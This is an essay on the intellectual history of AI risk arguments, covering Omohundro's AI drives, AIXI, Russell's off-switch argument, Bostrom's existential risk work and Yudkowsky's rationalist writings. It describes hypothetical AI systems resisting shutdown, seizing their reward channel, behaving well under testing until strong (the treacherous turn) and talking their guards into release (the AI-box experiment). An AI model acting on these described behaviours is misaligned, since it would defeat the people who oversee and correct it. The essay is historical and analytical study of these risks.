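Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued for many of these convergent aims four years before Bostrom. In *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008), he claimed that advanced AI systems of any design would develop certain tendencies unless their makers explicitly counteracted them. He presented the argument at a conference in Memphis in March 2008, and the transcript is *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009).

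His example is a robot that plays chess. If someone turns it off, it plays no more games, so by its own values it should resist. It should also try to get more computing power, and he saw no reason to assume it would avoid hurting people to do so. He said a badly designed robot would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

Omohundro relied more directly on Bayes than Bostrom did. To show that very different systems, from neural networks to theorem provers, would end up behaving like the ideal agent, he cited the expected utility theorem from economics. As he explained it, an agent has to act as if it were maximising expected utility, with probabilities that it updates by Bayes' rule, or it will be open to exploitation. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis might pay $10 for each move and, after three moves, be back where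 they started, $30 poorer. Competition and natural selection remove only the weaknesses that somebody is currently exploiting, but Omohundro thought that an AI that could rewrite itself would look ahead and remove the others too.

Bostrom partly disagreed. He accepted that a clever bookmaker can take money from someone whose probabilities are inconsistent, but argued that an agent that doesn't expect to meet such bookmakers, or never bets, loses little by leaving its beliefs inconsistent. Making them consistent also takes effort. Omohundro had allowed for this by saying that a system would remove its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive", but that qualification weakens the claim that every system will end up reasoning the same way.

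Bostrom also disliked the word "drive", because it suggests an urge that the machine feels and might resist. He noted that people don't have a drive to fill in their tax returns, although doing so helps them with most of their other aims. Hibbard (2014) raised a similar objection.

The talk contains an exception to the rule about goals. A chess robot might count its wins in a memory register. If its goal were to make that number as large as possible, it could stop playing and just increase the number. Omohundro thought its makers could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of what actually happens in the world, though this is hard to do.

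The argument about turning the robot off does not depend on the theorem. A robot that wants to play chess and can foresee the effect of being turned off has a reason to prevent it, even if its other preferences are inconsistent. The theorem matters for the broader claim that all sufficiently advanced systems will become like this.

### A perfect Bayesian with infinite computing power

Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, from the 1960s, specifies where the prior should come from, which most Bayesians leave open. It starts with every computer program that could have produced the data seen so far, and gives a program that is *n* bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so that each extra bit halves the weight. When new data arrive, it drops the programs that got them wrong and uses the weights of the rest to predict what comes next.

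Suppose the data are 010101. One program repeats "01" forever and is 10 bits long. Another prints 010101 and then only ones, and is 16 bits long. Both fit the data, but the shorter one has 64 (2⁶) times the weight. If these were the only two programs, the next digit would be 0 with a probability of about 98.5%. If it were 1 instead, the first program would be ruled out, however simple it was. This is ordinary Bayesian updating with a prior that favours simplicity.

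Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, explains what the theory leaves out. Someone who predicts the movements of the planets has no effect on them, but a chess player changes the game with every move. In the late 1990s the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, Legg's doctoral supervisor, combined Solomonoff's predictions with decision theory to get an agent called AIXI. It receives a reward from its environment at each step. A policy is a rule that says what to do after any possible history, and AIXI chooses the policy with the highest value:

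value of a policy = sum over programs of 2^(−length) × (total reward the policy would earn if that program were the real world)

AIXI therefore starts with Solomonoff's prior, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses actions using decision theory. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) calls it a mathematical model of "a super intelligent agent".

Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, used these ideas to define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", a definition quoted in *Safe Superintelligence*. His measure adds up how much reward an agent would earn in every computable environment, giving simple environments more weight. It doesn't depend on what the reward is for, so someone who accepts the definition has already accepted most of the orthogonality thesis. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part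 1*, Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had worked with Yudkowsky's institute, doubted that success at any goal whatever was the right way to think about intelligence.

AIXI also makes the danger easy to describe. It chooses actions to maximize its reward, and if people hand out the reward, it will learn this. Taking control of the reward may then have a higher value for it than doing what those people want, even if nobody gave it a harmful goal.

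But no one can build AIXI, because it would need infinite computing power. Legg admitted that attempts to scale the theory down had not produced practical methods that mainstream researchers used, and said that its main use so far was as a tool for studying superintelligence mathematically. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), by Jan Leike and Hutter, weakened the case for AIXI even as an ideal. Legg had cited a proof that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. The 2015 paper showed that, across all computable environments, every policy has this property, including terrible ones. It also showed that an unlucky choice of prior can make AIXI behave very badly. AIXI therefore gives a precise meaning to "a mind far more capable than ours" but leaves open whether such a mind will exist.

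### What a webcam would be enough for

In May 2008 Yudkowsky wrote "That Alien Message", a story about how much such a mind could learn from very little evidence. The stars begin to flicker, and humans, who in the story are much more intelligent on average than we are, realise that the pattern is a series of pictures from another universe. The pictures arrive years apart, so the humans have plenty of time to think about each one. They work out a great deal about the other universe's physics and about the much slower beings who live there and are running the humans' world as a simulation. By the time these beings might notice anything, the humans are far ahead of them.

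Yudkowsky wanted his readers to imagine themselves as the AI. He claimed that a Bayesian superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though it might not yet prefer that theory to Newton's.

The Bayesian idea here is that evidence rules out possibilities, and that most people waste nearly all of it. Each bit of useful information can halve the number of remaining hypotheses, so 20 bits are enough to pick one out of about a million. A single picture contains millions of bits, but most are redundant because one patch of sky looks much like the next. A falling apple also looks almost the same whether Newton or Einstein is right, so the likelihood ratio between the two theories is close to 1, and no amount of intelligence can change that. Yudkowsky's claim is defensible only because he said that the machine would consider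 relativity, rather than believe it.

The story adds to the case for concern by challenging the reassuring idea that an AI would have to do slow experiments before it could threaten anyone. Vinge makes a similar point without Bayesian reasoning, using a prisoner who has thousands of years to think for every day that passes outside. Neither example shows what the AI would want.

In the Horgan interview, Yudkowsky defended the intelligence explosion by applying Bayesian reasoning to actual evidence. He asked what happens when an AI makes an improvement of some size and then uses its greater intelligence to look for another. If the next improvement is *k* times as large and *k* stays above 1 for long enough, the result is an explosion. If *k* is below 1, the process fizzles. Horgan had called the Singularity an escapist fantasy. Yudkowsky replied that some people would be escapists whether *k*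 was above or below 1, so their escapism is almost no evidence about *k*.

He proposed asking instead what we should see today if improvement stopped near the human level. We might expect chess programs to have got stuck at about the strength of the best human players, but they didn't. Suppose their success had a 90% probability if there is no barrier near the human level and a 45% probability if there is. The likelihood ratio is 2, so someone who started at even odds should now be about 67% confident that there is no barrier. He also pointed out that hominids didn't need exponentially larger brains than chimpanzees to become more intelligent.

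These probabilities are invented, and the result depends on them. Chess is a narrow game, so a barrier in general intelligence might have no effect on it, which would bring the ratio close to 1. Hanson's observation that computer chips become harder to improve is evidence for the other side. Still, Bayesian reasoning is supposed to work this way, and no one in the argument about the brick went this far.

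Nearly all of this work came too late to explain Yudkowsky's change of mind in 2002. Omohundro's paper, Legg's thesis and the story are all from 2008. Only Solomonoff's theory and the first work on AIXI came before it.

### One textbook for both

*AI: A Modern Approach*, the textbook Taylor used in high school, presents Bayesian thinking together with the utility theory that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. Taylor told Metz that people at the RAND Corporation, the American military think tank, were working with such ideas before anyone applied them much to AI. When Metz called the Sequences almost mystical, she said a reader could get some of the same ideas from the textbook in a very different tone.

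She seems to be right about the shared background. The abstract of *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes expected utility maximisation as a perspective that AI and economics share. An AI student in the 1990s would have learned about the ideal agent in class, and someone who asked what would happen if such an agent worked very well could reach Omohundro's worries without reading Yudkowsky. But a generation of students learned from the same textbook and most of them never joined the rationalists, so the mathematics can't have been enough on its own.

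Yudkowsky's institute continued to work with these tools. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein, lists decision theory and "logical uncertainty" among the institute's research problems. Logical uncertainty is doubt about things that one could in principle calculate, such as a distant digit of pi. Standard Bayesian theory doesn't cover it, because the theory assumes an ideal agent that already knows every consequence of its beliefs. These researchers saw Bayesian theory as an incomplete description of a machine they hoped to make safe.

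### The argument without Bayes

We can now write the argument out and leave out everything Bayesian:

1. People may build machines that are much better than we are at achieving goals.
2. Being good at achieving goals doesn't guarantee having good ones.
3. We don't know how to give a machine exactly the goals we want.
4. For many goals, it helps to have more resources and to avoid being switched off.
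5. Such a machine could therefore come into conflict with us, and it would probably win.

Someone who had never heard of priors or utility functions could understand and dispute every step of the argument. The word "probably" in step 5 has its everyday meaning and doesn't depend on Bayesian theory. Muehlhauser and Helm, who worked at Yudkowsky's institute, open their own summary in much the same way, saying that a machine might improve itself until we can't stop it, and that this could be disastrous if its goals differ from ours.

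Stuart Russell, the British computer scientist who wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with Peter Norvig, argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that AI researchers have aimed at the wrong thing by building machines to achieve fixed objectives that people give them. People are bad at stating objectives completely. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then couldn't eat because his food turned to gold too. A robot told to fetch the coffee also has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it's off. Russell knew Omohundro's and Bostrom's work, so his book isn't independent evidence about the history. But his warning requires only a capable machine with an incomplete objective, which was Wiener's worry in 1960.

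Russell's solution uses probability. He wants machines to be uncertain about what people value and to learn it from how people behave. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its plan is worth 100 to us and a 40% chance that it is worth −100. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 60 − 40 = 20. If it first lets a person decide whether to switch it off, and the person always knows best, it gets 100 in the good case and 0 in the bad one, for an expected value of 60. So the robot should not disable its off switch. If it were certain that the plan was good, it would gain nothing by letting the person decide.

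This scheme is weaker when people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision one time in ten and the robot is 60% sure, asking is still better, because it is worth 50 and going ahead is worth 20. But if the robot is 95% sure, going ahead is worth 90 and asking is worth only 85, so it should go ahead without asking. Whether that is a disaster depends on whether the robot is right about what we value. Bayesian uncertainty gives the robot a reason to defer to people, and the danger returns as that uncertainty goes away.

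The basic argument doesn't need Bayesian reasoning, but two extensions need something like it. One is the expected-utility argument for trying to prevent a catastrophe even if it is unlikely. The other is Omohundro's claim that all advanced systems will come to resemble the ideal agent. Without that claim, step 4 applies only to machines that pursue goals in the relevant way, and we have to ask whether real machines do.

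### Are AI systems utility maximisers?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that the theorem behind Omohundro's claim proves less than it appears to. Any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that only twitches, for example, maximises one that gives the highest score to twitching in exactly that way, but it would not seek resources or resist being switched off. To predict that a machine will seize resources, we must first assume that its goals concern results in the outside world.

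Defenders can reply that developers want machines that get results, such as writing software and running businesses, not machines that twitch. This is a good reply, but it makes the argument depend on a prediction about what companies will want and what their methods will produce, rather than on a theorem.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley made a more technical objection in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). The standard theorems assume that an agent can rank any two options or is exactly indifferent between them. Suppose an agent prefers a holiday in Rome with $10 to the same holiday without it, but has no preference between either of these and a holiday in Oslo. If it swaps Rome with $10 for Oslo, and then Oslo for Rome without the money, it ends up $10 worse off. The agent can avoid this loss by never accepting an option worse than one it has already given up, even though no single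 utility function describes its preferences. Thornley hopes to use such gaps in preferences to build agents that don't resist being switched off.

An agent might find it useful to fill the gaps, or training might fill them, but exploitation alone doesn't force this to happen.

Developers don't write a utility function into large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They train a neural network to predict text and then adjust it with feedback. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, and found that larger models' choices fitted a utility function better than smaller models' did. This is some evidence that capable systems become more consistent without anyone planning it. However, a model may answer questions about outcomes consistently and still do nothing to bring those outcomes about.

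Taylor took a middle position in October 2025. She thought it more productive to study what kind of agency language models have than to assume that a very general model fits them, and said, "It should be an open question." She considered the argument stronger for future systems. Researchers try many techniques and keep the ones that produce AI with larger effects, and she argued that if they continue, they may eventually select a system that has large enough effects to take over, whatever its design. This argument does not rely on exploitation or consistent preferences, and is closer to natural selection than to decision theory.

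Davis had told Metz in August that Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, expects language models to plateau and more brain-like systems to overtake them. If Byrnes is right, we can learn little from today's chatbots about whether the ideal agent is a good model of a superintelligence. Taylor found Yudkowsky's thinking most convincing when she imagined a human relative from a million years in the future with a much larger and more efficient brain. She thought one such creature could probably conquer the world, and her reasoning didn't depend on its having a utility function.

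## Did Nick Bostrom reach the concern by a Bayesian route?

Nick Bostrom is the strongest candidate to have come to fear superintelligence through Bayesian reasoning. In 2000 he completed a doctorate on probability at the London School of Economics under Colin Howson, a leading Bayesian philosopher, and Craig Callender. But he had been writing about superintelligence since 1997, and he based his early case mainly on computer hardware and neuroscience.

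His thesis, *Observational Selection Effects and Probability* (2000), is about evidence that is biased by how it was selected. In 1936, for example, the magazine Literary Digest underestimated support for Franklin Roosevelt because it polled people with telephones, who were less likely to vote for him. An observation selection effect is a bias of this kind that arises because we must exist to observe anything. We were bound to find ourselves on a planet that can support life, so we can infer little from ours about how common such planets are.

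### The doomsday argument

The best-known puzzle in this field appears to show that humanity will die out fairly soon. The physicist Brandon Carter thought of it in the early 1980s, and the philosopher John Leslie developed it in *The End of the World* (1996).

Suppose that all humans are numbered in order of birth, and that you are about the 100 billionth. Suppose also that only two totals are possible, 200 billion humans or 200 trillion, and that you start by giving the smaller total a probability of 1%. If you are a random draw from everyone who will ever live, your chance of getting your number is 1 in 200 billion under the smaller total and 1 in 200 trillion under the larger. The likelihood ratio is 1,000, so the odds for the smaller total rise from 1:99 to 1,000:99, a probability of about 91%. Under that total, the remaining 100 billion people would all be born within about 800 years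 at today's birth rate.

A review of Bostrom's book *Anthropic Bias* starts from 60 billion humans so far, but the exact birth number hardly matters because the likelihood ratio depends only on the two totals.

The main objection is that this calculation leaves out the evidence that you exist. According to the self-indication assumption, your existence favours theories with more people, in proportion to the number of people. The larger total has 1,000 times as many people, so the odds for the smaller one fall from 1:99 to 1:99,000. Your birth number then multiplies those odds by 1,000, which brings them back to 1:99, so the probability of early extinction stays at 1%.

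Bostrom rejected this way out because he thought it had absurd consequences. He imagined physicists with two theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. Someone who accepted the self-indication assumption could tell them not to bother with an experiment, because the theory with more observers was already about a trillion times more likely.

But he didn't accept the doomsday argument either. In *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) he wrote that it "may be theoretically sound" but that we don't meet some of the conditions for applying it. His solution depends on which people you should count yourself as a random draw from. If you compare yourself only with people who live at about the same point in history, you should expect a birth number near 100 billion however many people come later. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so your birth number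 is not evidence about extinction. In his thesis he developed a version of the random-draw principle that, according to the thesis's abstract, "does not lead to the Doomsday argument".

Yudkowsky rejected the doomsday argument too. Bostrom announced the thesis to the extropian list on 16 June 2000 in *PhD-thesis on Observational Selection Effects*, and about half an hour later Yudkowsky replied that the argument was wrong because it would have predicted the end of the world shortly after the Industrial Revolution. Bostrom answered the next day that good probabilistic reasoning always misleads people in unusual positions. If everyone who ever lives guesses that the total number of people will be at most 20 times their own place in the birth order, the first 5% will be wrong and the other 95% right. He added that he thought something else was wrong with the argument.

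Even a sound doomsday argument would have little to do with AI, because the calculation is the same whatever kills us. If AI accounts for a tenth of the original 1%, it also accounts for a tenth of the 91%. The same is true of plagues or wars that started out equally likely. The argument might even count against a machine takeover. If superintelligent machines are observers like us and create trillions more, a takeover leads to a future with a great many observers, which the argument makes less likely.

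### Superintelligence before the doctorate

Bostrom took a master's degree in computational neuroscience in 1996, and his first paper on superintelligence reflects that training. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998), written in 1997, he argued that superhuman AI might arrive within the first third of the 21st century. He estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, which gives about 10¹⁷ operations a second. Moravec had used the retina to estimate a lower figure of 10¹⁴. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10¹². If computers doubled in speed every 12 to 18 months, they would reach Moravec's figure between 2004 and 2008 and Bostrom's between 2015 and 2024.

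Computers did pass 10¹⁴ on schedule, as he noted in a 2005 postscript. The software was harder to predict, and he made what he called "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough to copy them by about 2012. In 2008 he explained that he had only outlined the case for superintelligence arriving by 2033, and that he gave it less than a 50% chance.

The paper contains no Bayesian calculation and only one paragraph on danger. In that paragraph, Bostrom wrote that people might see superintelligence as a threat to human survival, and that it was contentious whether programmers could guarantee that the machines would be harmless. He expected people to build them either way, because the profits and military advantages were so large.

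He put more weight on the danger the following summer. In a draft FAQ entry he posted to the extropian list on 4 August 1998, he wrote that "the big question" was how to make superintelligence benefit humans rather than harm them. He thought this might be the most important task our species would ever face, and wanted economists, philosophers, military strategists and even science fiction writers to help. He posted the entry nearly two years before he submitted his thesis, and four months before his argument with Yudkowsky about whether superintelligences would be moral.

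He was also working on the doomsday argument in the late 1990s, and published an article about it in the journal *Mind* in 1999. These publications are too close in date to show which subject interested him first, though drafts or letters from before 1997 might. The papers show that he could make his case for superintelligence without his work on probability.

### A new category of risk

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He presented an early version of the paper in April 2001 at a meeting of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology. He sorted the risks into four groups. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions. In "crunches", humanity survives but never becomes a posthuman society, one whose people have greatly enhanced minds and bodies.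 In "shrieks", humanity becomes posthuman, but in a very narrow and undesirable form. In "whimpers", a posthuman civilisation slowly loses what we value.

He listed the bangs roughly in order of how likely he thought they were, although he didn't insist on the order:

1. Someone deliberately misuses nanotechnology.
2. A nuclear war kills everyone.
3. We are living in a computer simulation and its owners shut it down.
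4. People build a badly programmed superintelligence.

Most of what Bostrom took from probability theory is in this paper. He defined risk by the best estimate people can make at the time, even if the disaster later turns out to have been impossible. Before the first atomic bomb test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know it couldn't have, but Bostrom still counted it as an existential risk because nobody could be sure beforehand. This Bayesian view of probability lets people discuss the risk of a machine that no one has built.

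His work on selection effects also undermines a common reason for optimism, which is that humans must be hard to kill because we have survived for so long. Suppose that on one theory natural disasters sterilise 1% of planets like ours, and on another they sterilise 99.99%. As long as there are enough planets for some to produce observers either way, all observers will find that their own planet has survived. Our survival therefore has the same probability on both theories, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

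This matters for asteroids and natural diseases. It adds little to the case about AI, because humanity has no record of surviving superintelligent machines from which anyone could take comfort. The danger that draws most on Bostrom's research on selection effects is that we live in a simulation and it gets shut down. He had argued that if advanced civilisations run enough simulations of people like us, almost everyone with our kind of experiences is in one. He ranked a shutdown just above a badly programmed superintelligence.

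Bostrom concluded that it would be "misguided" to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%. He called this his subjective opinion and didn't show how he had calculated it. The figure covers every kind of existential risk, and he didn't give a separate one for AI.

The doomsday argument may have influenced him less directly. It only adjusts an existing estimate of the risk, so anyone who uses it has to estimate the risk first. Leslie surveyed possible disasters in his book, and Bostrom referred readers to that survey, called the book "excellent" and thanked Leslie for his comments. So although Bostrom rejected the argument, it could have helped to make extinction a serious subject for him. That is a plausible guess, but he also cites Drexler, Moravec and Vinge, and could have got the subject from them.

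Transhumanism shaped Bostrom's definition of existential risk. If humanity lived on happily for a million years but never developed the technology to become posthuman, this would be an existential disaster under his definition, one he called "technological arrest". Someone who sees nothing wrong with staying human would probably disagree. Bostrom had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in the same year as his FAQ entry, and nanotechnology and uploading, which extropians had discussed for years, appear throughout the paper. Still, one critic, writing for the IEET, a transhumanist think tank that Bostrom also co-founded, found his idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because Bostrom saw risk as a threat rather than an opportunity.

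### Why a small reduction in risk could matter so much

Bostrom put these risks ahead of other problems for ethical reasons. In the 2002 paper he proposed a rule of thumb, which he called Maxipok, to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster. He wrote that the subject would deserve very serious attention even if the probability of disaster were only about 1%, because so much was at stake. Good had reasoned in much the same way in 1970.

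"Astronomical Waste" (2003) contains the arithmetic behind this. Bostrom estimated that our supercluster of galaxies could support 10²³ humans at a time, if about ten billion of them lived around each of ten trillion stars. Each second of delay in settling it would then lose about 10¹⁴ potential lives. Bostrom still concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than developing technology quickly. The stars will last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would lose less than 1% of what is possible, while extinction would lose all of it. For a utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years.

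The conclusion depends on counting people who may never exist. If we care only about people who are already alive, we should be in much more of a hurry, since about 150,000 people were dying every day when Bostrom wrote. The calculation also applies to every cause of extinction, so to justify concern about AI in particular, someone still has to show that superintelligence is dangerous and that we can do something about it.

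In these years Bostrom wanted superintelligence to arrive early. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he imagined a machine that turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. Yet he concluded that people should develop superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could protect us from other dangers, especially nanotechnology.

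Suppose that superintelligence has a 10% chance of destroying us and nanotechnology a 20% chance, and that a superintelligence that doesn't destroy us would remove the danger from nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, we have to survive both, and our chance of surviving is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. If superintelligence comes first, our chance is 90%. But if hurrying raises the risk from superintelligence to 30%, our chance falls to 70%, and it would have been better to wait. Bostrom's advice to speed up therefore depends on people being able to hurry and be careful at once. He had excellent training in probability and took the danger seriously, and he still wanted to speed up.

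### The book of 2014

*Superintelligence* became a bestseller. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) said that the book wasn't meant to be deeply original and that Bostrom had brought the rigour of analytic philosophy to a messy set of ideas from the margins of academia. Brundage (2015), reviewing the book in the journal *Futures*, found it clearer and more comprehensive than the earlier literature, which was mostly conference papers, edited volumes and books by journalists.

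Bostrom argued that the first superintelligence might become powerful enough to shape the whole future. He based his case for the danger on the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence. An essay on the book from the IEET describes three ways he thought such a machine could fail catastrophically. In "perverse instantiation" it achieves its goal in a way its makers never intended. Asked to make people smile, for example, it might put electrodes in their faces. In "infrastructure profusion" it turns everything within reach into equipment for some modest task. In "mind crime" it creates conscious minds inside itself and mistreats them.

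Bayesian reasoning would help with another of his arguments, which he called the treacherous turn. A machine with bad goals might behave well while it is weak, because it knows people would otherwise switch it off. Suppose a safe machine always passes our tests and a scheming one passes 99% of the time. Someone who was 50% sure the machine was safe should be only about 50.3% sure after it passes. But Bostrom could explain the problem without any figures, because people already know that a prisoner may behave well before a parole hearing.

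Early in *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described an ideal Bayesian agent. He also used his work on selection effects, his most original work in probability, to suggest how we might survive a superintelligence. A machine that thinks it might be living in a simulation might behave well in case someone is watching.

### Who influenced whom?

According to the transcript that Davis published, Vassar told Metz in October 2025 that there wasn't much in Yudkowsky's work "that Bostrom wasn't saying three or four years earlier".

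| Idea | Bostrom | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence might not become moral by itself | 1998 | Late 2002, by his own account |
| Its makers should give it benevolent motives | 1998 | 2001, in *Creating Friendly AI* |
| It might use up the solar system to solve a mathematical problem | 2002, citing Yudkowsky | 2001, in *Creating Friendly AI* |
| It might persuade its guards to let it out | 2003, citing Yudkowsky | 2002 |
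| It could work out what we would want if we had thought longer and better | 2003, briefly | 2004, as a full proposal |

Vassar is right about the first two ideas, which are the most important in the table. Bostrom defended both in his exchange with Yudkowsky in December 1998. That doesn't mean he changed Yudkowsky's mind, since Yudkowsky credits other things in his memoirs.

Yudkowsky preceded Bostrom on the next two. Bostrom cited "Friendly AI 0.9", a draft of Yudkowsky's treatise, for the example of a machine that uses up the solar system. Yudkowsky had played the example down, but Bostrom listed it as a way the world could end. The example may be older than both versions, since Russell and Norvig credit a similar one to Marvin Minsky in their textbook.

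In the 2003 paper Bostrom cited Yudkowsky again for the proposal that a superintelligence's top goal should be "friendliness". He also mentioned "preliminary experimental evidence" that a confined machine could persuade someone to release it. The evidence was Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment. Yudkowsky played the machine in a text conversation and twice convinced his guard to let him out. This is weak evidence, because there were only two trials and Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret. Vinge had made the same prediction in 1993 without an experiment.

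The last row is ambiguous. Bostrom suggested asking a superintelligence how we would judge an outcome if we had thought about it for a very long time and had better memories and more intelligence. A year later Yudkowsky published "coherent extrapolated volition", a plan for a machine that acts on what humanity would want under roughly those conditions. Yudkowsky may have taken the idea from Bostrom, discussed it with him, or developed it from his own treatise. Bostrom examined the plan at length in 2014 and credited Yudkowsky with it.

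Bostrom's acknowledgements suggest that he didn't get his original interest from Yudkowsky. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* he thanked Hal Finney, Robin Hanson, Anders Sandberg and two others for their suggestions, but not Yudkowsky. In *Existential Risks* he thanked Hanson again, along with Brian Atkins, who was funding Yudkowsky's institute. Later, in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom included Yudkowsky in a long list of people whose discussions had informed his thinking.

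Bostrom also gave Yudkowsky an academic audience. In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which studied humanity's long-term prospects until it closed in 2024. The institute sponsored the blog Overcoming Bias when it began in 2006. Bostrom also edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) with Milan Ćirković, and the book includes two chapters by Yudkowsky.

Vassar told Metz that the institute "predate[s] the rationalist effort" and had focused mainly on the danger from AI since it began. When the institute was founded, Yudkowsky's was already five years old, and Overcoming Bias started only about a year later. The claim about AI is an exaggeration, because in the institute's early years Bostrom and his colleagues also worked on human enhancement, selection effects and other kinds of catastrophe.

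Vassar thought the two men differed mostly in how they tried to convince people. Bostrom wanted to win over the academic world by becoming a respectable part of it. Yudkowsky told people who didn't see the danger that they needed to learn to think better.

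## Why did a writer worried about AI write about human reasoning?

Yudkowsky first tried to build a movement around AI itself. His November 2002 fundraising appeal, *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, listed "building a Singularity movement" among the first steps on which his institute had already made progress. By February 2009 he had given up on this, and he told his readers that he had worked for years on launching such a movement but "it just wasn't getting traction". In the meantime he had decided to teach people how to think.

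### The people he couldn't find

From 2000 on, Yudkowsky made his case mainly on SL4, a mailing list that had split off from the extropians' list. The name is short for "Shock Level 4", his label for the most startling ideas about future technology. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, people there often frustrated him because they couldn't think in ways he considered obviously rational. He tried to teach them Bayes' theorem, failed, and went quiet to work on AI safety alone.

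On 30 April 2003, Yudkowsky posted an update about the institute to the list. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that he said it needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers". He also hoped to write "a book on the underlying theory and specific human practice of rationality", which he thought would attract people. He wrote this more than three years before the first of his later essays, which makes it the best evidence that they began as a plan to find help with AI.

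In the same year, he published "An Intuitive Explanation of Bayesian Reasoning". It opens with a question about breast cancer screening that most doctors answer with 70% to 80%, when the correct figure is 7.8%. It teaches the arithmetic and does not argue that AI is dangerous.

In *My recollection of how this all got started*, an early member of SL4 says he thinks Yudkowsky wrote the whole guide out of frustration with the member's own "inability to do some basic Bayesian reasoning". By then, he says, many people on the list were already convinced that AI would be dangerous, but they were "all too stupid to help". If he is right, Yudkowsky was teaching Bayes to people who already shared his worry because he wanted them to be able to help.

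The author wrote the memoir about twenty years after the events, and he admits that his timeline is fuzzy. He says Yudkowsky argued from about the start of the list that AI was dangerous by default, but in 2000 Yudkowsky still wanted any superintelligence as fast as possible. Still, the author has little reason to invent a story about his own inability to do the sums.

### Two chapters and a blog

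In 2006 Yudkowsky drafted two chapters for Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, published in 2008. One of them, "Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks", surveys psychological research and hardly mentions machines. In one experiment he describes, researchers asked three groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in ponds of oil. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. If people's concern barely grows when the number of victims rises a hundredfold, they may not care much more about the end of humanity than about an ordinary disaster.

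Yudkowsky also complained that people who would never think of hurting a child hear about the risk of extinction and wonder whether humanity deserves to survive. He didn't mention that he had asked much the same question on the extropian list in 1998.

The other chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", is about the danger from AI, but much of it is still about human error. Yudkowsky recalled old science fiction magazine covers that showed an alien monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist had assumed that a creature with a completely different evolutionary history would find her attractive. Yudkowsky thought people made the same mistake when they assumed that an intelligent machine would share their motives.

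Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias in November 2006. Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* lists 21 contributors from one of the blog's earliest snapshots. Hanson, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Sandberg and Finney had all taken part in the extropians' debates of the 1990s. Others, such as the economist Justin Wolfers, came from ordinary academic life. So transhumanists wrote for the blog from the start, though transhumanism was not its official subject.

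On a page of his website titled *Overcoming Bias*, Yudkowsky says that he wrote daily about human rationality on the blog of that name from August 2007 to May 2009, and that the blog got about a quarter of a million page views a month. He had suspected that he would write faster if he forced himself to publish every day. These posts make up most of the Sequences. AI became a main subject only towards the end, with the essays about his own past in the autumn of 2008 and a long debate with Hanson that November and December. By then he had published hundreds of posts about evidence, bias, language and physics.

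### The ban

Yudkowsky soon decided he had overdone it. On 9 February 2009, in *And Say No More of It*, he announced that LessWrong would open with a two-month ban on discussing Friendly AI and the Singularity. A test version of the site went live on 26 February, members could post from 5 March, and the ban lasted until the end of April. It covered "the singularity and Artificial General Intelligence", according to LessWrong's *Topic that must not be named*. Members began calling his employer "The Institute that Must Not be Named".

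The reason given in the site's notice was to prevent topic drift while the community was getting established. Yudkowsky gave other reasons in his own post. He said he had written too much about AI because it had been "building up painfully" in his head for years, and he wanted to restore the balance. He also thought that a site for a general audience might shrink and disappear if it narrowed to one subject, and that some subjects, including AI, tend to drive people crazy even when there is truth behind them.

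Yudkowsky worried most about how AI affected people's motivation. He had found that people who promoted rationality for the sake of safe AI were less keen than those who simply thought rationality was a good thing. Handing out flyers about rationality, for example, might bring in supporters, who might bring in money to pay for theorists, who might one day work out how to build a safe machine. People with this goal had an extra reason to hand out the flyers, but the work seemed so dull compared with the machine that nobody wanted to do it.

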